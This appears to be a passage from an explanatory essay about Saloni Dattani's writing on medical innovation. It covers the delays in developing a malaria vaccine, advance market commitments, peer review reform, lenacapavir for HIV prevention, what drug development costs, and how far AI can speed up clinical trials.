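| 1955 to early 1960s | The WHO tried to eradicate malaria with existing tools, mainly the pesticide DDT. Field scientists left research to run the campaign, and American research funding shrank. |
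| 1998 to 2001 | RTS,S cut infections by 34% over four months in a trial of 300 Gambian men. The US Army lost interest, and the drug company GSK would go on only if others shared the cost. |
| 2001 to 2008 | Researchers tested older children, then younger ones, then infants, and repeatedly ran short of money. |
| 2009 to 2015 | Phase 3 trials took place in several African countries. |
| 2015 to 2019 | The WHO asked for pilot studies, and researchers needed four years to raise the money, hire staff and begin. |
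| 2019 to 2021 | The pilots ran for two years before the WHO recommended the vaccine widely. |

The phase 3 trial included more than 15,000 infants and young children at 11 sites, according to a review by Beeson and colleagues (2019). Dattani and her co-authors put the vaccine's efficacy at 56% in children aged 5 to 17 months and 31% in younger infants, with protection fading after a year. Beeson and colleagues give 50.4% for the older group over 12 months. Their figure covers every child assigned to the vaccine, including any who missed doses, so it better reflects what a health service could expect.

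The WHO had reasons for asking for more evidence in 2015. Meningitis had been more common among older children who received the vaccine, and deaths had been more common among vaccinated girls, though the numbers were small and the WHO doubted that the vaccine was responsible. Two researchers from earlier trials also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the vaccine reduced deaths. The pilots found no increase in meningitis or deaths. The request for more safety data was defensible, but the system took four years to start collecting the data, which is much harder to defend.

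### The weak market and advance market commitments

Health spending in sub-Saharan Africa is only about $73 per person per year, so a company can't recover its costs by charging a high price there, and a malaria vaccine would have few customers in rich countries. Vaccine candidates are also likely to fail. If 94% do, it takes about 17 candidates to get one success, although many fail early and cost less than a full set of trials.

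Large buyers don't necessarily help. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, supplies 90% of those used in Africa. Once a company has paid for research and factories, such a buyer can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. The company foresees this and doesn't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The social value of a vaccine is far larger than its market. People lose about 46.4 million years of healthy life to malaria annually. Even at $100 per year, those years are worth $4.6 billion, and preventing 40% of the loss would be worth nearly $1.9 billion a year. Spending on malaria vaccine research has been about $160 million a year.

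An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. In 2004, Glennerster and Michael Kremer proposed one worth $3.2 billion for malaria, which would have paid $13–15 per person for the first 200 million people immunised. Suppose the guaranteed price is $15 and the vaccine costs $2 per person to make. The country receiving it pays the $2, and the funders add the rest:

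subsidy = ($15 − $2) × 200 million = $2.6 billion

That money covers the company's research and factories. In return, the company must keep the price countries pay close to $2. If no vaccine arrives, or no country wants it, the funders pay nothing. Ordinary research grants cost the same whether or not the work succeeds, and officials have to guess which team will do best.

The main real-world example targeted pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that was killing about 800,000 young children a year. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against the strains common in poor countries, and three vaccines qualified. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal vaccination rates caught up with global levels five years faster than rates for rotavirus vaccines, which had Gavi funding but no such commitment. By 2021, the pneumococcal vaccines had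 saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

The pneumococcal scheme is better evidence about delivery than about invention. The vaccines from GSK and Pfizer were already in late-stage trials before it launched and won approval in 2010, a year after the launch, so it can't have caused anyone to invent them. The figure of 700,000 lives saved also measures the effect of the vaccines, some of which would have reached poor countries without the scheme. Dattani and her co-authors reply that politicians and companies prefer targets they know they can hit, and that commitments suit distant targets better because failure costs the funders nothing. Their argument is reasonable, but the pneumococcal scheme can't confirm it.

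Setting the price is also difficult, because companies know their costs and have an incentive to exaggerate them. According to the essay, funders will tend to be generous, and for a distant target the companies know little more than the funders do. But the price could still be wrong. If it is too low, no money is wasted, but years may pass before anyone realises that the offer attracted nobody.

Imitators are also a problem, because a second company can copy the approach once the first has shown that it works, and then take much of the subsidy. Paying only the winner would be too harsh on a rival that finished a day later, so the authors suggest rewarding the best vaccine that arrives within a window of, say, six months. The second malaria vaccine, R21, targets the same protein as the first, RTS,S, and the WHO recommended it in October 2023, two years after RTS,S. A six-month window would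 have excluded R21, even though RTS,S was in short supply and another vaccine was badly needed.

### How much one history can prove

The essay makes a strong case that some of the delay was avoidable. The pilot studies, for instance, could have begun without any new scientific discovery. Its case is much weaker on how many years more money would have saved, because we can't observe what would have happened if malaria research had been well funded. By 2004, when Glennerster and Kremer made their proposal, RTS,S had already been in field trials for six years. A commitment might have shortened the gaps between trials, but researchers would still have had to follow thousands of children to see who fell ill.

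Comparing malaria with other diseases helps only a little. Tuberculosis mostly affects poor people and is also biologically difficult, so the slow progress against it fits either explanation. Diseases that still lack a vaccine are a selected group, since each is difficult to vaccinate against, unprofitable or both. HIV is a useful counterexample because money from rich countries has supported vaccine research since the 1980s, but no vaccine has been licensed yet.

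Many of the people quoted on the lack of money are scientists who had to seek funding themselves. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* also relies on experts in the field, and blames both the parasite's biology and a lack of urgency and funding. These sources are probably right that both mattered, but their testimony can't show how much of the 141 years was due to each.

### Peer review and the division of labour

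Dattani's other main subject at the magazine is metascience, the study of how people fund, conduct, review and publish research, and how they could do it better. In *Real peer review has never been tried* (2022), she pointed out that most journals only began requiring peer review in the 1970s and 1980s. In peer review, a journal asks other scientists to criticise a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Researchers spent an estimated 100 million hours on this in 2020, mostly unpaid. A paper takes about nine months on average to get into *Nature*, and 34 months to get into a top economics journal.

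The verdicts are also unreliable. Most papers have one to three reviewers, who often disagree, and by one estimate it takes at least four or five to reach a consistent average rating. If the ratings of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3 between reviewers' ratings, the combined rating has a reliability of 0.46 for two reviewers and 0.68 for five. But finding five reviewers for every paper would lengthen the delays.

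Dattani therefore looked at ways to speed reviewers up, including paying them. In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues gave one group of reviewers six weeks, gave another four weeks, and offered a third $100 for finishing within four weeks. They told a fourth group that the journal would publish how long each reviewer took. All three changes made reviewers faster, and the money worked best. Review quality didn't appear to suffer, although the measures Dattani mentions, report length and the editor's final decision, are crude.

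A commenter on Daily Nous' *The Case for a Peer Review Market* (2024) suggested that payment could make people less willing to review out of duty. Chetty's team found no sign of this. After the payments stopped, reviewers who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the shorter deadline. But the team tested a small bonus at one journal, which is weaker evidence about a whole profession that comes to expect a fee. EASE's *There is no easy fix to peer review but paying referees and* (2024) also raises ethical risks and doubts about whether payment is sustainable. At $50 an hour, 100 million hours of reviewing would cost $5 billion a year, though reviewers and their universities already bear most of that cost.

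Dattani also proposed a central platform where authors would submit a paper once, have it reviewed and then choose among journals. She compared it to the single form that British students use to apply to several universities. In the interview with Yeoh, she welcomed a similar system for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the methods before the researchers have any results, and the results are published whatever they show. A shared review would avoid a lot of repetition. But authors who get an unfair review can currently try another journal with new reviewers, so a central platform would need some form of appeal.

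Her larger proposal is to make reviewing a job, with universities and companies setting up teams to check code, images or statistics, because few scientists can judge every part of a paper. One of her examples is Elisabeth Bik, who left a biotech company to look for manipulated images full-time. *Professionalising peer reviewers* goes further and describes a system in which research institutions would employ certified, full-time reviewers. But Aczel and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that scientists also review to keep up with their field, and that junior scientists learn to evaluate research by reviewing it. Professional teams would be well suited to checking images and code, but giving them all reviewing would take away part of scientists' training.

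*The speed of science* (2021), an essay Dattani co-wrote on the division of labour in research, uses the same idea. It applies Adam Smith's account of specialisation to science. People get better at a task they do all the time and start to invent tools for it. A project would have separate theorists, statisticians, programmers, writers and "Red Teams" hired to criticise the work. Independent reviewers would also be under less pressure to be kind to colleagues. As a practical example, Dattani told Yeoh about RECOVERY, a British trial that tested around 20 COVID-19 treatments. It recruited patients and measured results through one shared system, so nobody had to build a new trial for each drug.

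RECOVERY worked well because much of running a trial is the same from one drug to the next. Forming a hypothesis or interpreting a strange result is harder to delegate. Dattani caught the coding mistake in her own thesis because she could see that a result was impossible, and a programmer who didn't know the subject might have missed it. Specialists also have to understand each other, and a team of ten has 45 pairs who might need to talk. The case for division of labour is therefore strongest for data management, code-checking and running trials.

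### Outlook and ownership

By its own description, *Works in Progress* looks for "new and underrated ideas to improve the world", and its popular articles include pieces on housing, Japanese railways and weight-loss drugs. But Dattani told Yeoh that she avoids calling herself an optimist. Many useful treatments and vaccines already exist but don't reach most of the people who need them, which gives her some hope but also makes her a little cynical.

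A magazine with this aim is likely to favour problems that seem to have a solution. The malaria essay ends by recommending a policy that one of its authors had promoted for almost two decades, which the essay discloses. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has approvingly cited the essay's account of how research stalled, but it is not an entirely independent source, because Glennerster became its president in 2024. Vox included Dattani in its Future Perfect 50, a list of people it admires for trying to improve the future.

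The Nation (2025) attacked another publication, *The Argument*, whose backers include Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison, arguing that writers who depend on billionaires' goodwill may come to see demands for redistribution as illiberal. The same worry could apply to *Works in Progress*, and a promise of editorial independence doesn't fully answer it, because an owner can buy a magazine whose views it already likes. However, the founders had chosen the magazine's subjects and outlook two years before Stripe bought it. In Study Hall's *Who Gets to Make a Magazine in 2026?*, three media workers at publications owned by technology companies said they had found the work successful and fulfilling.

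Avoiding topics that involve Stripe's interests keeps the magazine from promoting its owner, but it also means readers won't find much scrutiny of the payments industry there. It isn't always clear which topics involve those interests. In 2022, Stripe launched Frontier, an advance market commitment for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the next year the malaria essay recommended such commitments for vaccines. Glennerster's proposal was much older than Frontier, so there is little reason to suspect that Stripe influenced the essay, but the magazine could easily have added a note telling readers about the connection.

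## The Hard Drugs podcast and what slows new medicines

Dattani and Jacob Trefethen launched *Hard Drugs* in June 2025, a podcast about how to speed up medical innovation and get medicines to the people who need them most, according to Works in Progress' *New podcasts*. At the time, Trefethen led science and global health research funding at Open Philanthropy, Dattani said in the first episode, *Lenacapavir*.

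Dattani and Trefethen, the hosts of *Hard Drugs*, go through the history and biology of each subject in great detail. One reader complained that a five-hour first episode was the wrong way to win an audience. Later episodes range from 18 minutes on insulin to more than four and a half hours on AI. Others cover proteins, statins, the hepatitis B vaccine, weight-loss drugs and the second malaria vaccine. The show notes list the papers behind each episode and correct mistakes, such as Dattani's statement that a heart beats a trillion times in a lifetime (it's about 2.5 billion).

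Works in Progress and Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, first produced the show together, but by May 2026 its description named only Works in Progress. Dattani still has a link to Coefficient Giving, which lists her as a volunteer adviser on clinical trials in its Abundance & Growth programme. Trefethen's employer has also paid for some of the research the hosts discuss, including a trial of a cholera vaccine. Trefethen says this openly, but a funder is likely to think well of the research it chose.

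### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir prevents HIV infection with two injections a year. HIV carries its genes inside a capsid, a cone-shaped shell made of about 1,500 copies of one protein. Once the virus is inside a cell, the capsid travels to the nucleus, where the virus inserts its genes into the cell's DNA. Lenacapavir binds between neighbouring capsid proteins. This makes the shell too rigid and covers the sites the capsid uses to enter the nucleus, so the virus can't establish an infection. In people who already have HIV, the drug also causes new viruses to form defective shells.

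The drug works in very small amounts. An injection under the skin of the abdomen leaves a deposit that dissolves over about six months. The older method of prevention, a daily pill, works well for people who take it every day, but many don't.

Dattani and Trefethen rely on two large trials from 2024, PURPOSE 1 (Linda-Gail Bekker and colleagues) and PURPOSE 2 (Colleen Kelley and colleagues). Both compared lenacapavir with daily pills. F/TDF is the older pill, and F/TAF is a newer version.

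| Trial | Participants | Infections on lenacapavir | Infections on daily pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE 1 | Young women in South Africa and Uganda | 0 of 2,134 | 39 of 2,136 (F/TAF), 16 of 1,068 (F/TDF) |
| PURPOSE 2 | Men and gender-diverse people in seven countries | 2 of 2,179 | 9 of 1,086 (F/TDF) |

Researchers assigned people to the groups at random and gave everyone both injections and pills, one of which was a dummy. Nobody received only dummies, because it would have been unethical to withhold a method that works. To estimate how many infections would have occurred without any drug, they looked for signs of recent infection in the people they screened for each trial. This gave about 2.4 infections per 100 people per year in both trials. Comparing the drugs with this estimate is weaker evidence than comparing the randomised groups, because people who join a trial also get regular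 testing and advice.

In PURPOSE 1, the women assigned to pills caught HIV at a rate of about 2 per 100 per year, hardly less than the estimated rate without any drug. Blood tests showed that most of them weren't taking the pills regularly. The trial therefore shows that lenacapavir protects people far better than pills in practice, which is what a health service needs to know. It doesn't show that lenacapavir is better than a pill taken regularly. No one given lenacapavir was infected, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.19 per 100 per year, which would still be a reduction of about 92%.

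American regulators approved lenacapavir to prevent HIV in June 2025, and its manufacturer, Gilead, set a US list price of more than $28,000 a year. That September, the Gates Foundation and other funders announced deals with Indian manufacturers to sell generic versions for about $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027. Until the generics arrive, those countries depend on doses from Gilead, mostly bought with donors' money. But cuts in global health funding have hit HIV prevention particularly hard, according to the International AIDS Society's *Rethinking prevention*.

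Even at $40, the drug's cost-effectiveness depends heavily on who gets it. If 2.4% of a group would otherwise catch HIV each year and the drug prevents nearly all of those infections, it costs about $1,700 per infection prevented. In a group with a tenth of the risk, it costs about $17,000. Clinics also have to find people at risk, test them and get them to come back every six months. The HIV prevention organisation AVAC calls the science "still the easy part" in its *PX Pulse*. The podcast episode is titled "The miracle drug that could end AIDS", but that outcome depends on health systems being able to deliver the drug.

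### How a drug comes to cost a billion dollars

Another 2026 episode is about why drug development costs a billion dollars when computer chips have become so much cheaper. The rising cost of developing drugs is known as Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*. That is a fall of about 99% over 60 years. Part of the reason may be that a new drug now has to improve on antibiotics, statins and other drugs that already work.

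Most of the billion dollars isn't the cost of testing the drug that succeeds. Suppose phase 1 trials cost $10 million, phase 2 costs $30 million and phase 3 costs $120 million. A drug that passes all three costs $160 million. But suppose only 50% of candidates pass phase 1, 30% of the remainder pass phase 2 and 60% of those pass phase 3. The average candidate then costs

$10m + (0.5 × $30m) + (0.15 × $120m) = $43 million

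and has a 9% chance of approval. The company must therefore spend about $478 million for each drug that succeeds.

The other large item is the cost of capital. Investors wait years for any return and could have put their money elsewhere. If they expect 10% a year and the average dollar goes out six years before approval, the cost becomes

$478m × 1.1⁶ ≈ $850 million

The numbers in this example are invented, but real estimates have the same pattern. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the average cost of a new drug at $172.7 million for the successful drug alone and $879.3 million with failures and capital costs included, according to Solomon (2024), in *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million*. With failures but not capital costs included, their estimate is about $516 million.

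Other estimates are much higher. In 2014, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated $2.558 billion, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development* (2014). This included $1.395 billion in money spent and $1.163 billion in forgone returns. Olivier Wouters and colleagues later estimated $1.3 billion, and Labmate Online's *How Much Does Drug Development Cost?* (2021) reports concern that companies exaggerate their costs to justify high prices.

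Differences in the data explain some of the disagreement. Tufts used confidential figures from ten large companies, which outsiders can't check. Wouters's team used public accounts, but found usable data for only 63 of 355 drugs, with small companies overrepresented. Whether forgone returns are a cost at all is also disputed. They aren't money that anyone spent, so calling $2.6 billion the bill for a drug is misleading. But companies have to consider them when deciding whether to start a project, as do funders when deciding how large an advance market commitment should be.

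### What Dattani thinks is holding medicine back

Dattani's answer to the cost problem is mostly about trials. In April 2026, she told Jim O'Shaughnessy that clinical testing takes about a decade on average, and that effective drugs now in the pipeline won't reach patients for another ten years. When he asked for examples, she had none in mind and was inferring this from how long recently approved drugs had taken. The inference is sound, but the delay looks worse in hindsight because, while those drugs were in trials, nobody could tell them apart from the ones that failed.

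She doubts that animal experiments are a good way to screen drugs. They can reveal dangerous side effects, but they can also lead researchers to reject drugs that would work in people, just as testing chocolate on dogs would wrongly suggest that it is poisonous to humans. She would prefer very small early trials in people with severe conditions who are willing to take the risk, followed by larger trials of the drugs that look promising. This would avoid some misleading results from mice, but the first patients would face dangers that an animal test might have revealed.

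O'Shaughnessy asked her for three changes that wouldn't need a huge investment:

- Patients could tick a box on an ordinary medical form to say that trial researchers may contact them.
- Companies could test several drugs in one trial with a common protocol, as the RECOVERY trial did for COVID-19.
- Researchers could deposit their trial data on a secure platform where others could learn from it, including from failures.

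Shared trials need fewer participants. Testing five drugs in separate trials, each with 200 people on the drug and 200 on placebo, takes 2,000 people, while testing them in one trial with a single placebo group of 200 takes 1,200. But if that placebo group happens to do unusually badly, all five drugs will look better than they are. Companies also have to agree on what to measure, and they may not want a direct comparison with a competitor.

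Childhood leukaemia is her best example of what coordination can do. Few hospitals see enough cases to run a useful trial alone, so doctors across the United States, and later Canada and Europe, enrolled children in shared trials, which mostly compared doses and combinations of drugs. She says five-year survival rose from about 15% before the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, more because of better treatment regimens than new drugs.

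Changing what a trial measures can save even more. Zika is usually mild but can cause severe birth defects, and a trial measuring birth defects would need hundreds of thousands of participants. In an October 2025 episode, Dattani and Trefethen discuss deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers who aren't pregnant, which might take a few hundred people or fewer. However, such a trial can't directly show that a vaccine prevents birth defects, and deliberate infection would be indefensible for a disease like rabies.

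### Whether AI can remove the bottleneck

In July 2025, Dattani called AI for science both underrated and overrated. She was excited about using it to predict and design proteins, but thought people were neglecting the questions of who would collect the data to train it and how anyone would test its predictions in patients. Three months later, she and Trefethen devoted an episode to a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so", and Dattani said she didn't think it would.

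Her argument about data starts from the fact that AI has done best where scientists had already built large, well-organised collections, as they had for protein structures. Much of medicine has nothing comparable. For example, researchers investigated a cluster of the nerve disease ALS in a small Alpine town and found that all 13 patients had eaten false morels, a toxic wild mushroom, while none of the people they compared them with had. An AI system couldn't have found this in the literature, because nobody had written it down. (The link still needs confirming, since people looking for the cause of an illness may remember unusual meals better than healthy people do.)

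She also points out that researchers can't use a correlation alone to decide what to treat. An AI system might find a pattern in the blood that predicts a disease, but a drug that removes the pattern could leave the disease unchanged. Drugs that clear amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's don't cure it, so the plaques can't be the whole explanation.

Dattani expects AI to help find new uses for old drugs. Scientists tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but it also caused vomiting and stomach pain. Others later paired it with a second drug that blocks its effects in the gut, and the combination became a schizophrenia treatment in 2024. An AI system that read every trial report might have found this use sooner. It would also produce many false leads, because some of the thousands of possible drug-disease matches will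 look good by chance.

Neither host expects AI to cure everything in a decade, but Trefethen is slightly more hopeful. He thinks AI could bring sudden jumps in parts of medicine, as it did with proteins, and that large numbers of AI scientists could have effects that are hard to predict.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speculated that trials might take only a year once AI gets better at designing drugs. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had remarked in an interview that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Dattani, whose views are close to Teslo's, later co-interviewed her about trial reform for Works in Progress' *How to speed up clinical trials*.

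Amodei has a point, because better drugs make for smaller trials. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of effect)²

so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Researchers stopped an early trial of the HIV drug AZT ahead of schedule after 19 people had died on placebo and only one on the drug. Better drugs would also reduce the cost of failure. In the invented example above, raising the pass rate in phase 2 from 30% to 60% would cut the cost per approved drug from about $850 million to $600 million.

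But even though lenacapavir is about as effective as a drug can be, PURPOSE 1 took almost three years, from its first participants in 2021 to its results in 2024. Researchers had to recruit thousands of women and then wait for infections to occur in the other groups. Safety testing is even harder to speed up. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people on the drug. The COVID-19 vaccine trials were both large and fast, finishing within a year with 30,000 or more participants each. They had advantages that didn't depend on AI: a very common disease, eager volunteers, regulators who reviewed data as it came in, and governments willing to pay for later phases before the earlier ones had finished.

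So far, AI has clearly sped up the search for drugs, but there is little sign that the drugs it helps find are more likely to work. Sceptics cited by Drug Target Review say AI-discovered molecules progress through trials at about the same rate as others. However, there are few of these molecules, and scientists designed them with older systems, so this is weak evidence about what current AI can do.

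The most advanced case is rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate in about 18 months. Human trials began around 2022. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml over 12 weeks at the most successful dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and picking the best of three doses tends to overstate the effect. Insilico dosed the first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. By then the drug will have spent about eight years in human testing, several times as long as it took to discover.

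Dattani's argument about missing data may hold up less well over time than her argument about trials. Some medical data doesn't exist, but much of it is only scattered, and AI agents are good at gathering it. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in September 2026, of the Virtual Biotech, a group of up to 37,000 AI agents that reviewed published clinical trials and identified a promising lung cancer treatment. This is close to the use of AI she predicted for old drugs and existing records, on a scale no human team could match. Companies such as Formation Bio, the subject of *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026), are now applying AI to the trials themselves. Software can match patients to trials and take over paperwork, which would remove some of the delays Dattani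 complains about, but it will still take time for patients to get better or worse.
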